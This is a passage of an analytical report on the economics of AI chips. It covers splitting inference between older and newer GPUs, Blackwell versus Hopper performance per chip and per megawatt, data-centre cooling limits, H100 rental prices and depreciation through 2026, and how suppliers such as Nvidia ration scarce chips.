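A 32-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 64 gigabytes. A chip that reads 2 terabytes a second needs 32 milliseconds to read it once. Each pass during decode produces one token for each user in the batch, while a single pass during prefill processes the whole prompt, which may be thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time in prefill. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, found that an A100 reading a 4,000-token prompt left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle.

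A developer can therefore run the two phases on different chips. After reading the prompt, the prefill chip sends its intermediate results, called the KV cache, to the decode chip. For an 8,000-token prompt and a 32-billion-parameter model, the cache is about 2 gigabytes and takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to send over a fast network link. The user waits that much longer for the first word unless the software sends each layer's results while the chip is still working on later layers.

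#### Which phase suits the older chip

Liu, Xu and Hu (2025) note in *Cronus* that older chips usually have less computing power and less memory. If the older chip does the prefill, long prompts queue in front of it. If it does the decode, it has too little memory to hold many users' caches, and the newer chip has to wait.

Cronus splits the prefill between two chips. The older chip processes the first part of the prompt, and the newer chip processes the rest while generating answers to earlier requests. For each request, the software estimates how long each part would take and divides the prompt so that both chips finish together. On pairs of an A100 and a smaller A10 or A30, Cronus had higher throughput than running all of the prefill on one chip and all of the decode on the other. It also had shorter worst-case waits than sending whole requests to either chip.

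*inference-fleet-sim* (2026) calculated the cheapest combination of A100s and H100s for a given load. That combination ran prefill on the A100s and decode on the H100s, and cost 35% to 46% less than running both phases on the same chips. In the model, an H100 costs 1.82 times as much as an A100 but decodes 2.5 times as many requests per second, so it does about 37% more decoding per dollar. Prefill required so little work that a single A100 could handle it at 100 requests per second.

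The saving came with a slower first token. When the researchers required the first token within 100 milliseconds, the split no longer worked and H100s had to do everything. These results come from a simulation and depend on the prices and mix of requests used in it.

#### A test with real chips

Wei and colleagues built a working system, HMA-Serve, that used an A100 for decode and four Tenstorrent Blackhole chips for prefill. A Blackhole costs about $1,300 and uses GDDR, a cheaper type of memory common in gaming computers. They compared the system with two A100s, one for each phase, on four sizes of the Qwen3 model. They counted only requests that met limits on the wait for the first token and the speed of the answer.

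HMA-Serve handled 2.3 times as many such requests with the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.2 times as many with the 14-billion and 1.85 times as many with the 32-billion. It did worse with the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, handling 24 requests a second against 45.6. The prompts in that test were short, and a single A100 could process them faster than the four cheaper chips. Its best result per dollar of hardware was 4.8 times that of the A100s.

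The comparison is with a chip from 2020, so a pair of Blackwell chips might narrow or reverse the gap. The result still matters for allocation because high-bandwidth memory has been the main limit on AI chip production since 2025. Companies that make prefill chips without this memory don't compete with Nvidia for the scarcest component, and an old A100 can still do the part of the work that needs it.

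#### Large models need large groups of chips

Newer systems have the greatest advantage with the largest models. Many of these are mixtures of experts, which have many specialised parts but use only a few for each token. The chips that hold the experts must exchange results for every token, so they need fast links.

In one comparison from its public InferenceX benchmark, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as an eight-chip B200 server when each user received 125 tokens a second from DeepSeek-R1. Both systems use Blackwell chips. Software could spread the model's experts over 32 chips with fast links in the rack, but over only eight in the server. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the links between servers at one-eighteenth of the speed of those inside a rack.

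Hopper servers also hold eight chips, so they have the same disadvantage in addition to slower processors. CoreWeave, which rents out both generations, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s and on four GB300s. Each GB300 produced six times as many tokens as each H100, according to Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100*. The two groups had similar total memory, 1,280 and 1,152 gigabytes, so much of the difference probably came from dividing the model among fewer chips.

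An older chip is therefore a better substitute when the model is small enough for one server, or when nobody is waiting for the answer. A job that summarises documents overnight can run on Hopper with a modest loss of efficiency. Older chips are least suited to a coding assistant that runs on a very large model while a user waits.

### How much faster Blackwell is per chip

The most widely used tests are the MLPerf benchmarks. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, sets the tasks and reviews the results that chip makers submit. Nvidia calculated most of the published comparisons between generations of its own chips, and MLCommons did not review every figure in them.

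The table shows how fast Blackwell chips are relative to the same number of Hopper chips. The training figures come from Nvidia, and the fine-tuning figure comes from an earlier Nvidia post. The inference rows are calculated from Nvidia's published throughput figures.

| Test | Hopper chip | GB200 | GB300 | Source of the Hopper result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 405B on 512 chips, mid-2025 | H100 | 2.2 | – | Reviewed by MLCommons |
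| The same test in the next round, against the mid-2025 Hopper result | H100 | 3.2 | 4.2 | Reviewed by MLCommons |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 8 chips | H100 | 2.5 | – | Reviewed, from an earlier round |
| DeepSeek-R1, no limit on response time | H200 | 3.2 | 4.7 | Nvidia's own measurement |
| DeepSeek-R1, with limits on response time | H200 | 4.2 | 5.2 | Nvidia's own measurement |

In the first row, 512 Hopper chips took 269 minutes and 512 Blackwell chips took 121. Blackwell was therefore 2.2 times as fast, a little below the 2.5 times expected from peak 8-bit arithmetic. A round later, the same GB200 system reached 3.2 times Hopper's speed because of better software and a switch to 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell processes in hardware. The later figure somewhat overstates Blackwell's lead because Nvidia did not update the Hopper result, and Hopper software improves as well. Nvidia reported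 a 10% gain for the H200 in fine-tuning shortly after the mid-2025 round.

Nvidia also claims that the GB200 provides almost twice as much training per dollar as the H100. Nvidia divided the MLPerf speeds by published rental prices, and MLCommons did not check the result. Developers with long contracts pay different prices, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Software can change which of two chips is faster. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compared the B200 with the newer B300 on eight-chip servers. The B200 produced 16% more tokens than the B300 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 24% to 27% more with a 70-billion-parameter one. The B300's extra speed is mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, which these runs did not use, and the software for it was unfinished. One of the B300 servers also missed the researchers' response-time targets until the software was finished.

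Blackwell has since become an older generation. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that in September 2026 a Rubin rack delivered up to 3.7 times the inference throughput of a GB300 rack. But software alone raised the GB300's inference throughput by up to 2.7 times between the rounds of September 2025 and April 2026, according to Nvidia. The gain was smaller in some tests. In April, 288 GB300 chips produced 2.5 million tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, or about 8,700 per chip, which is 1.5 times the September 2025 figure.

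A developer that keeps a chip for several years gets these improvements without buying anything. Hopper probably gets fewer of them now, because many depend on 4-bit hardware that it lacks and Nvidia has more reason to tune the chips it currently sells.

### Computing power per megawatt

A developer that is short of electricity cares more about speed per megawatt than speed per chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt powers about 690 H100s, or enough GB200 chips to match about 1,210 H100s, which is 1.76 times as much computing power.

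That ratio uses peak arithmetic, which the MLPerf results show is a poor guide to some kinds of work. Multiplying each measured speed-up by the ratio of the chips' power gives a more realistic range. With other IT equipment included, an H100 draws 1,453 watts, a GB200 chip 2,090 and a GB300 chip about 2,216.

| Kind of work | GB200 per megawatt, compared with Hopper | GB300 per megawatt, compared with Hopper |
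|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Training, mid-2025 | 1.5 | – |
| Training, next round | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no limit on response time | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with limits on response time | 2.9 | 3.4 |

To match 1,000 GB200 chips in training, a developer would need 2,200 to 3,200 H100s, which would raise its power use from about 2.1 megawatts to between 3.2 and 4.6 megawatts. These power figures are rough because they assume that every chip draws its full rated power, which is rarely true in practice.

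Nvidia has advertised a much larger advantage. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company, citing SemiAnalysis data, said GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper. That figure is a best case for inference that needs very fast responses, such as coding assistants. To respond that quickly, a Hopper server can probably serve only a few users at a time, so it uses almost its full power to produce very little output. The table is a better guide to most other work.

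### Cooling and older data centres

A GB200 rack draws about 132 kilowatts for its servers and a GB300 rack about 140. An older data-centre hall might supply and cool about 20 kilowatts per cabinet, enough for two servers with eight H100s each. Such a hall can't take either rack, even if the building has enough power.

Almost all of the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and in an older hall air has to carry it away. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree that it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees on its way through the cabinet, the flow it needs is:

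*20 kW ÷ (1.2 × 15) ≈ 1.1 cubic metres a second*

*132 kW ÷ (1.2 × 15) ≈ 7.3 cubic metres a second*

Fans can't easily push that much air through one tightly packed cabinet. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so about two litres a second would be enough. Blackwell racks therefore use liquid cooling, which needs pipes, pumps and equipment to release the heat outside. Each cabinet also needs heavier power cables. Microsoft had to redesign its liquid cooling and power distribution for OpenAI's first large GB300 cluster, according to Buck in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*.

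This weakens the case for replacing Hopper chips that are already running. A hall with 100 cabinets of 20 kilowatts each, or 2 megawatts in all, holds about 1,600 H100s. If the owner rebuilt it, the same power would run 15 GB200 racks with 1,080 chips, equivalent to about 2,700 H100s. The owner would gain about 70% more computing power but would have to pay for new cooling and go without 1,600 working chips for many months, which is a serious loss in a shortage.

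Blackwell chips also come in eight-chip servers, some of them air-cooled. These fit older data halls more easily than full-rack systems do, but they put fewer chips in each cabinet and lack the fast links that connect chips across a rack. The missing links may matter little for smaller models.

### Moving to another maker's chips

A developer that can't get the newest Nvidia chips can also turn to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of Google's TPU fleet provides about 1,010 H100-equivalents, which puts its power efficiency between that of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. It estimates about 750 for a megawatt of Trainium2, slightly better than Hopper.

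Software makes it hard to move a model to another maker's chip. Chips spend most of their time on short, highly tuned routines called kernels, and a kernel written for one maker's chip usually runs badly or not at all on another's. Engineers have to replace the kernels, choose number formats that suit the new chip, divide the model differently to fit its memory and links, and check that the results are still correct.

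Tenstorrent chips store numbers in an 8-bit format and arrange them in square tiles, while the A100's software expects 16-bit numbers in rows. For HMA-Serve, Wei and colleagues had to write a kernel to convert one into the other. A simple version took 72 milliseconds per request, which would have slowed every answer, but the tuned version took about 1.5. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes another system for splitting inference between different makers' chips, which needed a separate software layer to reconcile their memory layouts.

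Developers can train one model on two makers' chips at once. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) divided an 8-billion-parameter model into 15 layers on AMD chips and 17 on Nvidia chips, and a smaller model into 12 and 16. The experiment used only a few chips, so it shows that the approach works but gives little evidence about its use at scale.

Developers don't publish what a full move to another chip costs them. Nvidia raised the GB300's training speed on the DeepSeek-V3 model to 1.3 times its earlier level in three months by changing kernels, number formats and the balance of the pipeline. By that rough measure, a developer that moved to another chip without equivalent tuning would lose about a quarter of its potential speed.

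The cost of moving to another maker's chips is largely fixed, but the benefit grows with the number of chips. Suppose a move takes 100 engineers a year and costs $100 million. That is less than 0.1% of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Google, so even a tiny saving per chip-hour would repay it. The same move would not be worthwhile for a start-up that spends $10 million a year on computing. A start-up can still use another maker's chips if the maker or an open-source project has already adapted the model it wants to run, but it has little control over which models they adapt.

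Public benchmarks don't show how well the alternatives perform after such tuning. Google did not enter its current TPU in the April 2026 round of MLPerf's inference tests and entered no TPU in the previous round, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different models and system sizes, so their results are only partly comparable. The best evidence that TPUs can replace Nvidia chips in frontier work is indirect. Anthropic, which knows how Claude runs on both, has committed to five-year TPU leases.

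## Rental prices and the working life of older chips

Rental prices show how much customers will pay for the work an older chip can do. By November 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than a year earlier, although Nvidia had released two newer generations of chips.

No exchange publishes a standard price for a chip-hour. Customers and cloud companies negotiate most rentals privately, so analysts have to ask them about prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and buyers. The firm reports the range of the middle half of the answers and checks it against actual transactions, including some it arranged.

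### H100 rents since 2023

The price of a one-year contract is a good measure of scarcity because smaller developers use these contracts, as do large developers that have run out of reserved capacity. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes the price history below.

| Period | One-year H100 rent per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
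| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Hopper rents rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, returning to their spring 2024 level, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation. Supply also grew more slowly than planned. Memory became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

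Large AI companies renewed their contracts for Hopper chips (H100s and H200s), so those chips did not return to the market. When SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of just 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had nothing to rent.

SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that combines its survey with prices from cloud companies' websites and gives the largest clouds extra weight. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, so it showed none of the increase. Cloud companies rarely change their posted prices, even when they have no chips left to rent.

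Advertised H100 prices remained above actual rental prices in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from neoclouds was $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 for 28 November. EconoTimes did not name the index in either article, and neither the $2.74 nor the $2.95 figure exactly continues the one-year series.

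In October, the venture capital firm a16z used separate data from Ornn, which tracks rental transactions, to calculate that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Together these figures suggest that an H100 rented for between $2.70 and $3 an hour in late 2026, roughly 60% to 75% above the October 2025 low.

S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, which may improve the public data. These prices cover only on-demand rentals and cheaper rentals that the provider can interrupt, so they leave out the long contracts that make up most of the market.

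### Renewals at higher prices

On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer. She also said that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

IREN, a neocloud that builds its own data centres, has reported a similar increase. It told investors that it had contracted H100s to a frontier developer at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Neither company gave the price in dollars. A two-year contract ending in late 2026 would have started in late 2024, when the typical one-year rent was $2. Twice that is $4, well above what the indexes show for an H100, so doubled rates are probably the top of the market rather than the norm. In March, SemiAnalysis had heard of customers renewing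 H100s at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

The H200, the other Hopper chip, accounts for part of the increase. a16z found that its rent rose 160% between January and October. By 28 November it rented for $6.88 an hour, 2.3 times as much as the H100, probably because of its larger memory. But its rent rose 14.7% in a single week, which suggests that the figure is based on few deals and may be unreliable.

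CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors in the summer that the company had signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. He did not disclose the price or the number of chips. CoreWeave's finance chief added that only a very limited share of its fleet was coming up for renewal, so these contracts are a small sample. Older data halls often cannot power or cool Blackwell racks, so the main alternative to keeping A100s there is leaving the space empty.

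### Signs of weaker prices

Some rents began to fall soon after Kress spoke. SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had dropped 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. If B300 rents had risen 60% by then, a 10% fall would still leave them 44% above their starting point.

Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little, but rising significantly for large, well-connected blocks. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so he had a reason to say this. He was also looking to rent GB300s for Grok.

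SpaceX has cut prices for its smaller customers. Sen, citing SemiAnalysis in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, reports that Blackwell chips now cost $10 to $12 an hour, down from $15 to $15.50. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% less than Ornn's average of $6.53.

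The Information has reported that some AI companies rented more chips than they needed and are now reselling the surplus, and that multi-year rents have fallen sharply. 郑 contrasts this with the index providers' finding that rents had stayed fairly stable. Both could be right, since the indexes draw mostly on data from neoclouds and may miss customers who sublet chips.

### What long contracts imply about future rents

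Cloud companies charge much less per hour for long contracts than for short ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculated that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt each year, while five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. IREN has since signed a five-year contract at $22 million per megawatt each year.

Part of the discount pays for certainty, because a cloud company can borrow more cheaply against five years of guaranteed income. Another part reflects an expectation that rents will fall. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put the rent of a GB300 in July at $6.75 an hour for one year and about $4.00 for six years. If the six-year price were simply the average of the one-year prices expected over that period, then:

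*6 × $4.00 = $6.75 + 5 × (average rent in the later years)*

The later years would average $3.45, about half the first year's rent. A steady decline of about 22% a year would produce the same average and leave the GB300 renting for about $2.00 in its sixth year. Customers who commit for six years probably get a discount for taking on the risk, so the market may expect a slower decline. But even in a severe shortage, cloud companies accepted contracts that make sense only if they expect chips to lose much of their value.

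### When to switch off an old chip

The owner of an H100 has already paid for it, so its purchase price no longer matters to the decision. Running the chip pays as long as the rent exceeds the costs that would end if the owner switched it off. Electricity is the easiest to calculate. The sum below rests on three assumptions:

- The chip and its share of the server and other IT equipment draw 1,453 watts, based on Epoch AI's figures.
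- Cooling and power losses add 30%.
- Electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.

*1.453 × 1.3 × $0.08 ≈ $0.15 an hour*

At $2.95 an hour, the rent is almost 20 times the cost of the electricity, and even at the low of $1.70 it was 11 times the cost. If repairs, staff and space came to four times the electricity bill, the total would still be only about $0.75 an hour. An A100 costs about $0.10 an hour to power. By this rule, an owner with electricity to spare should run old chips until they break or nobody wants to rent them.

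The calculation changes when the data centre has no spare power, because every old chip then uses electricity that a new one could use. The owner should compare rent per kilowatt instead of rent per chip. A GB200 chip draws 2,090 watts on the same basis, 1.44 times as much as an H100, so it has to rent for more than 1.44 times as much to earn more from the same power. Electricity prices and the 30% overhead do not change the comparison because they affect both chips equally.

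| Old chip and date | Rent per hour | Rent per kilowatt-hour of IT power | GB200 must rent for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.17 | $2.45 |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.62 | $3.38 |
| H100, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $2.03 | $4.24 |
| H200, 28 November 2026 | $6.88 | $4.74 | $9.90 |

On 28 November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and a B300 for $10.85. If they draw as much power per chip as a GB200 and a GB300, they earned $4.56 and $4.90 per kilowatt-hour. Both figures are well above the H100's, but the B200's is slightly below the H200's. The B300 figure equals about $43 million a year per megawatt, close to what CoreWeave earns on its shortest contracts, so the power assumption seems reasonable.

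#### Adding the purchase price

The new chip also has to pay for itself. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, put the capital cost of GB300 systems at $37.40 per watt, or $37,400 per kilowatt. Spread over five years of continuous use, this comes to:

*$37,400 ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ $0.85 per kilowatt-hour*

Interest at 6% would add about $0.13. After these costs, a GB300 rented at the B300's November price earns about $3.90 per kilowatt-hour. Replacing H100s with GB300s would gain an owner about $1.90 per kilowatt-hour, while replacing H200s would lose about $0.80.

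The gain from replacing H100s depends on November's Blackwell rents lasting for five years, which is unlikely. An owner who instead signed a six-year contract at July's price of $4.00 an hour would earn $1.81 per kilowatt-hour, or about $1.09 after subtracting the purchase price. Replacing H100s would then be worthwhile only if they would otherwise have rented for an average of less than about $1.60 an hour over the same six years. These figures leave out the cost of rebuilding the hall and the rent lost during the work, both of which favour keeping the older chips.

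### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys chips, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Suppose a cloud company spends $60 billion on chips. If it expects them to last six years, it charges $10 billion a year against its profits. If it expects three years, it charges $20 billion a year, so its reported profits are $10 billion lower in each of the first three years. The choice moves profits between years without changing the cash the company has spent.

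The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were depreciating their chips over too many years. He said they assumed chips would last five or six years, while Nvidia was releasing a new design about every year. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 as a result. In 2024, an unnamed Google architect had estimated that a data-centre GPU lasts only one to three years.

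Kress replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Intrator told CNBC that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave had immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

Full utilisation shows that the chips still work and that somebody wants them, but it is a weak answer to Burry because a company can keep an old chip busy by cutting its rent. Intrator's answer is better because it includes a price, though it covers only one batch. SemiAnalysis' survey suggests that the batch was unusual, since the typical price of a one-year H100 contract in November 2025 was 58% of what it had been in late 2023.

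#### Whether a shortage can settle it

Before rents rose, they were close to what a six-year working life would predict. A rent that started at $3.05 in early 2023 and fell in a straight line to zero over six years would have been about $1.78 in October 2025, when the actual rent was $1.70. By March 2026 the straight-line figure was about $1.57, while the actual rent had risen to $2.35. a16z made a similar comparison in October and found that every GPU it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a six-year straight line implied.

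This comparison favors the cloud companies more than it appears to. If a chip's rent falls in a straight line to zero over six years, the chip earns 75% of its lifetime income in the first three. Straight-line depreciation charges only 50% of the chip's cost in those years, so the company's early profits look better than its later ones will. The rent has to stay well above that line for the accounts to match the chip's earnings. Many chips' rents did so in 2026, but the H100's did not in October 2025.

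The estimate of one to three years was wrong as a prediction of how long chips stay in use, since A100s from 2020 and H100s from 2023 were still earning money in 2026. The October 2025 low in rental prices is better evidence of this than the shortage, because even then an H100 earned far more than its electricity cost.

No one yet knows how much a chip will earn in its fifth and sixth years. Cloud companies first rented out H100s in early 2023, so those chips will enter their fifth year in early 2027 and their sixth in early 2028, and by then supply may have caught up with demand. Nishball and colleagues pointed out in their July article that lenders have no active derivatives market and no good reference for what a used GPU will be worth. A contract such as CoreWeave's for A100s is better evidence than a current rent because the customer has committed to pay until 2029. However, CoreWeave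 has published too little about the contract for anyone to calculate the A100's value.

Future rents also depend on what customers will pay for the chips' output. According to Kress, the price of tokens fell by nearly 60% between May and November, so a chip had to produce about 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that sustained profits are unlikely soon because rents are rising while token prices fall. He reports that usage has surged while spending on AI has slowed sharply. If that continues, the companies that rent chips will eventually be unable to pay current rents.

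Older chips are more exposed to falling rents because they produce fewer tokens. Nishball and colleagues found in their May article that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup, at about 70% higher total cost. Most benchmarks show a much smaller gap, so this is close to a worst case for the H100. If GB300s were plentiful at $10.85 an hour and all customers ran that kind of work, an H100 could rent for only about $0.64 an hour. That would still be four times its electricity cost, but only about a fifth of the November rent.

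## Economic theory and a working internal market for chips

H100 rents rose by more than half between October 2025 and late 2026, but Nvidia and TSMC were much slower to raise their prices. In a textbook market, a seller with too many orders raises its price to the market-clearing level, where buyers want only as much as it can supply. A seller that charges less has to ration, as Nvidia does with its queue.

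In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues pointed out that Nvidia and TSMC had barely raised prices, although memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. They estimated that a Rubin system would cost $38.10 per watt, against $37.40 for a GB300 system, even though Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. At that price, a cloud company could rent out a Rubin chip for $4.92 an hour and earn its usual return. A customer who paid the same rate per unit of peak computing power as on a GB300 would pay as much as $12.25 an hour.

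If those figures are right, an allocation of Rubin chips is worth up to $7.33 an hour per chip, or about $64,000 a year. The cloud company and its customers would share that value. The upper figure is probably too high because it relies on advertised peak speed. The same analysts' more cautious estimate of $9.63 an hour is still nearly twice the minimum.

Prices for many servers with Nvidia chips are due to rise by more than 15% in early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Nishball and colleagues thought Nvidia could charge about 40% more and still offer computing power more cheaply than past trends would suggest, so the increase probably closes only part of the gap between what Nvidia charges and what it could charge.

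### Why a seller might keep its price low

A buyer of AI chips has to pay for a building, power and cooling before it can use the chips. *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) shows that a seller whose customers must make such investments can sometimes earn more by committing to a price and rationing than by always charging the market-clearing price.

Suppose a small cloud company values a chip at $50,000 and must spend $10,000 on a building before it knows whether chips will be scarce. If they are scarce and Nvidia charges the market-clearing price, the chip costs $50,000 or more and the company cannot recover the $10,000. If Nvidia instead promises to charge $35,000, and the company has a two-in-three chance of getting the chip, its expected gain is:

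*⅔ × ($50,000 − $35,000) = $10,000*

That is just enough to justify the building. Nvidia gives up some revenue during the shortage but gains a customer for the years when chips are plentiful. The downside is that some chips go to buyers with less valuable uses for them.

This theory predicts stable prices that buyers know in advance, which is how Huang described Nvidia's policy to Patel. He said Nvidia keeps to its quoted price even if demand soars, because he prefers "to be dependable". He also said Nvidia has no legal contract with TSMC after almost 30 years, and that each side sometimes gets the better deal. The coming price rise may test his promise. According to Fortune, the increase depends on when a system ships, so some customers may pay more for systems they have already ordered.

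Nvidia may also want to keep many customers in business. If it sold to the highest bidders, a few rich companies might take most of the chips and then push for lower prices when demand weakened. On this theory, small buyers should get more chips than they would win in an auction, along with help paying for them. The AI Compute Partnership fits this prediction, but Nvidia's prices fit it less well. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia charges most customers about the same for GPUs but can charge neoclouds twice as much as hyperscalers for a network switch. Higher networking costs add about 10% to what a neocloud pays for a whole cluster.

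Nvidia may also avoid steep price rises because it fears competition law. It already faces antitrust scrutiny, and a steep rise during a shortage would attract more. Nishball and colleagues expected Nvidia to raise prices on memory first, since regulators worry less about memory than about GPUs. The 2027 increases do depend partly on how much memory a system has. But that would also be true if Nvidia and the server makers were only passing on higher costs, so it is weak evidence that antitrust fears shape Nvidia's pricing.

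High prices also encourage customers to replace Nvidia's chips with their own designs. This threatens Nvidia's sales more in later years than in the short run, because those designs need the same scarce components. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that sales of TPU systems contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter, so Nvidia's restraint on prices has not stopped a rival from growing.

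Finally, Nvidia may have been slow to react. In *Is Industrial Organization Valuable for Understanding Macroeconomics?*, Carlton reviewed evidence that prices in some industries fail to adjust for long periods. One explanation is that changing prices is costly. Another is that a seller who knows its customers well may do better by choosing which of them to supply than by changing its prices. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia still assumed that customers would pay less for computing power each year.

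If slowness is the main reason, Nvidia's prices should eventually catch up with demand. Under the other explanations, the gap should last as long as the shortage. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. Its prices are therefore not catching up yet, although most of the price rises will take effect after that quarter.

Of these explanations, the need for customers to invest in advance has the most support, because it matches both Huang's account and the way companies build data centres. The others could also be true. TSMC's restraint on prices also protects Nvidia's competitors. Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more, and Nishball and colleagues believe he meant it because Nvidia could afford higher prices more easily than its rivals.

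### Three buyers and 100 chips

A supplier that doesn't charge the market-clearing price needs another rule, and the rule affects how much useful work the chips do. Suppose a supplier has 100 chips to rent, and three buyers want 140 between them:

- A frontier developer wants 60 chips and would gain $10 an hour from each.
- A cloud company wants 60 chips and would gain $6 an hour from each.
- A start-up wants 20 chips and would gain $12 an hour from each.

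The most valuable division gives the start-up and the developer everything they want and the cloud company the remaining 20 chips:

*20 × $12 + 60 × $10 + 20 × $6 = $960 an hour*

| Rule | Developer's chips | Cloud company's chips | Start-up's chips | Value per hour | Value lost | Supplier's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue at $4, cloud company first and start-up last | 40 | 60 | 0 | $760 | $200 | $400 |
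| Priority tiers at $5.50 and $4 | 60 | 20 | 20 | $960 | $0 | $520 |
| Auction | 60 | 20 | 20 | $960 | $0 | $600 |
| Auction when the start-up can pay only $5 | 60 | 40 | 0 | $840 | $120 | $600 |
| Long contracts at $4, signed before the start-up existed | 60 | 40 | 0 | $840 | $120 | $400 |

The queue does worst because buyers' order of arrival is unrelated to how much they gain. If the cloud company sublets 20 of its chips to the start-up and 20 to the developer, the value returns to $960, but the cloud company keeps part of the gain. Neoclouds do something similar when they buy chips at Nvidia's price and rent them out at market rates.

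With priority tiers, buyers choose in advance how early the supplier will serve them, and pay more for a higher place. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that such contracts can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market, where the price changes with demand. In the example, the cloud company would gain only 50 cents an hour on each chip in the top tier. In the ordinary tier it would get one in three of the chips it wants and gain $2 an hour on each, an average of 67 cents per chip wanted, so it chooses the ordinary tier. The developer and the start-up have more to lose by waiting, so they pay for the top tier. The supplier therefore doesn't need to know what the chips are worth to each buyer.

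Wilson notes that rationing by priority is common in industries whose output cannot be stored. Computing power is one example, since nobody can save an unused chip-hour for later. The weakness of priority tiers is that buyers choose their place before they know exactly what they will need. If the cloud company suddenly had a job worth $15 per chip-hour, that job would still have to wait.

An auction can respond to that change, but it serves the most valuable use only if that buyer has the money. Long contracts are less flexible. If the developer later needs only 30 of its 60 chips and cannot sublet the rest, the buyers lose another $300 an hour. However, the supplier may have needed those contracts to borrow the money for the chips, and might not have bought the chips otherwise.

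#### When equal shares work better

In 1977 Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a market price with giving everyone the same ration. He defined a buyer's need as what it would buy if all buyers had the same income. In his model the advantage of using a price is:

*variance of needs − variance of purchases due to unequal incomes*

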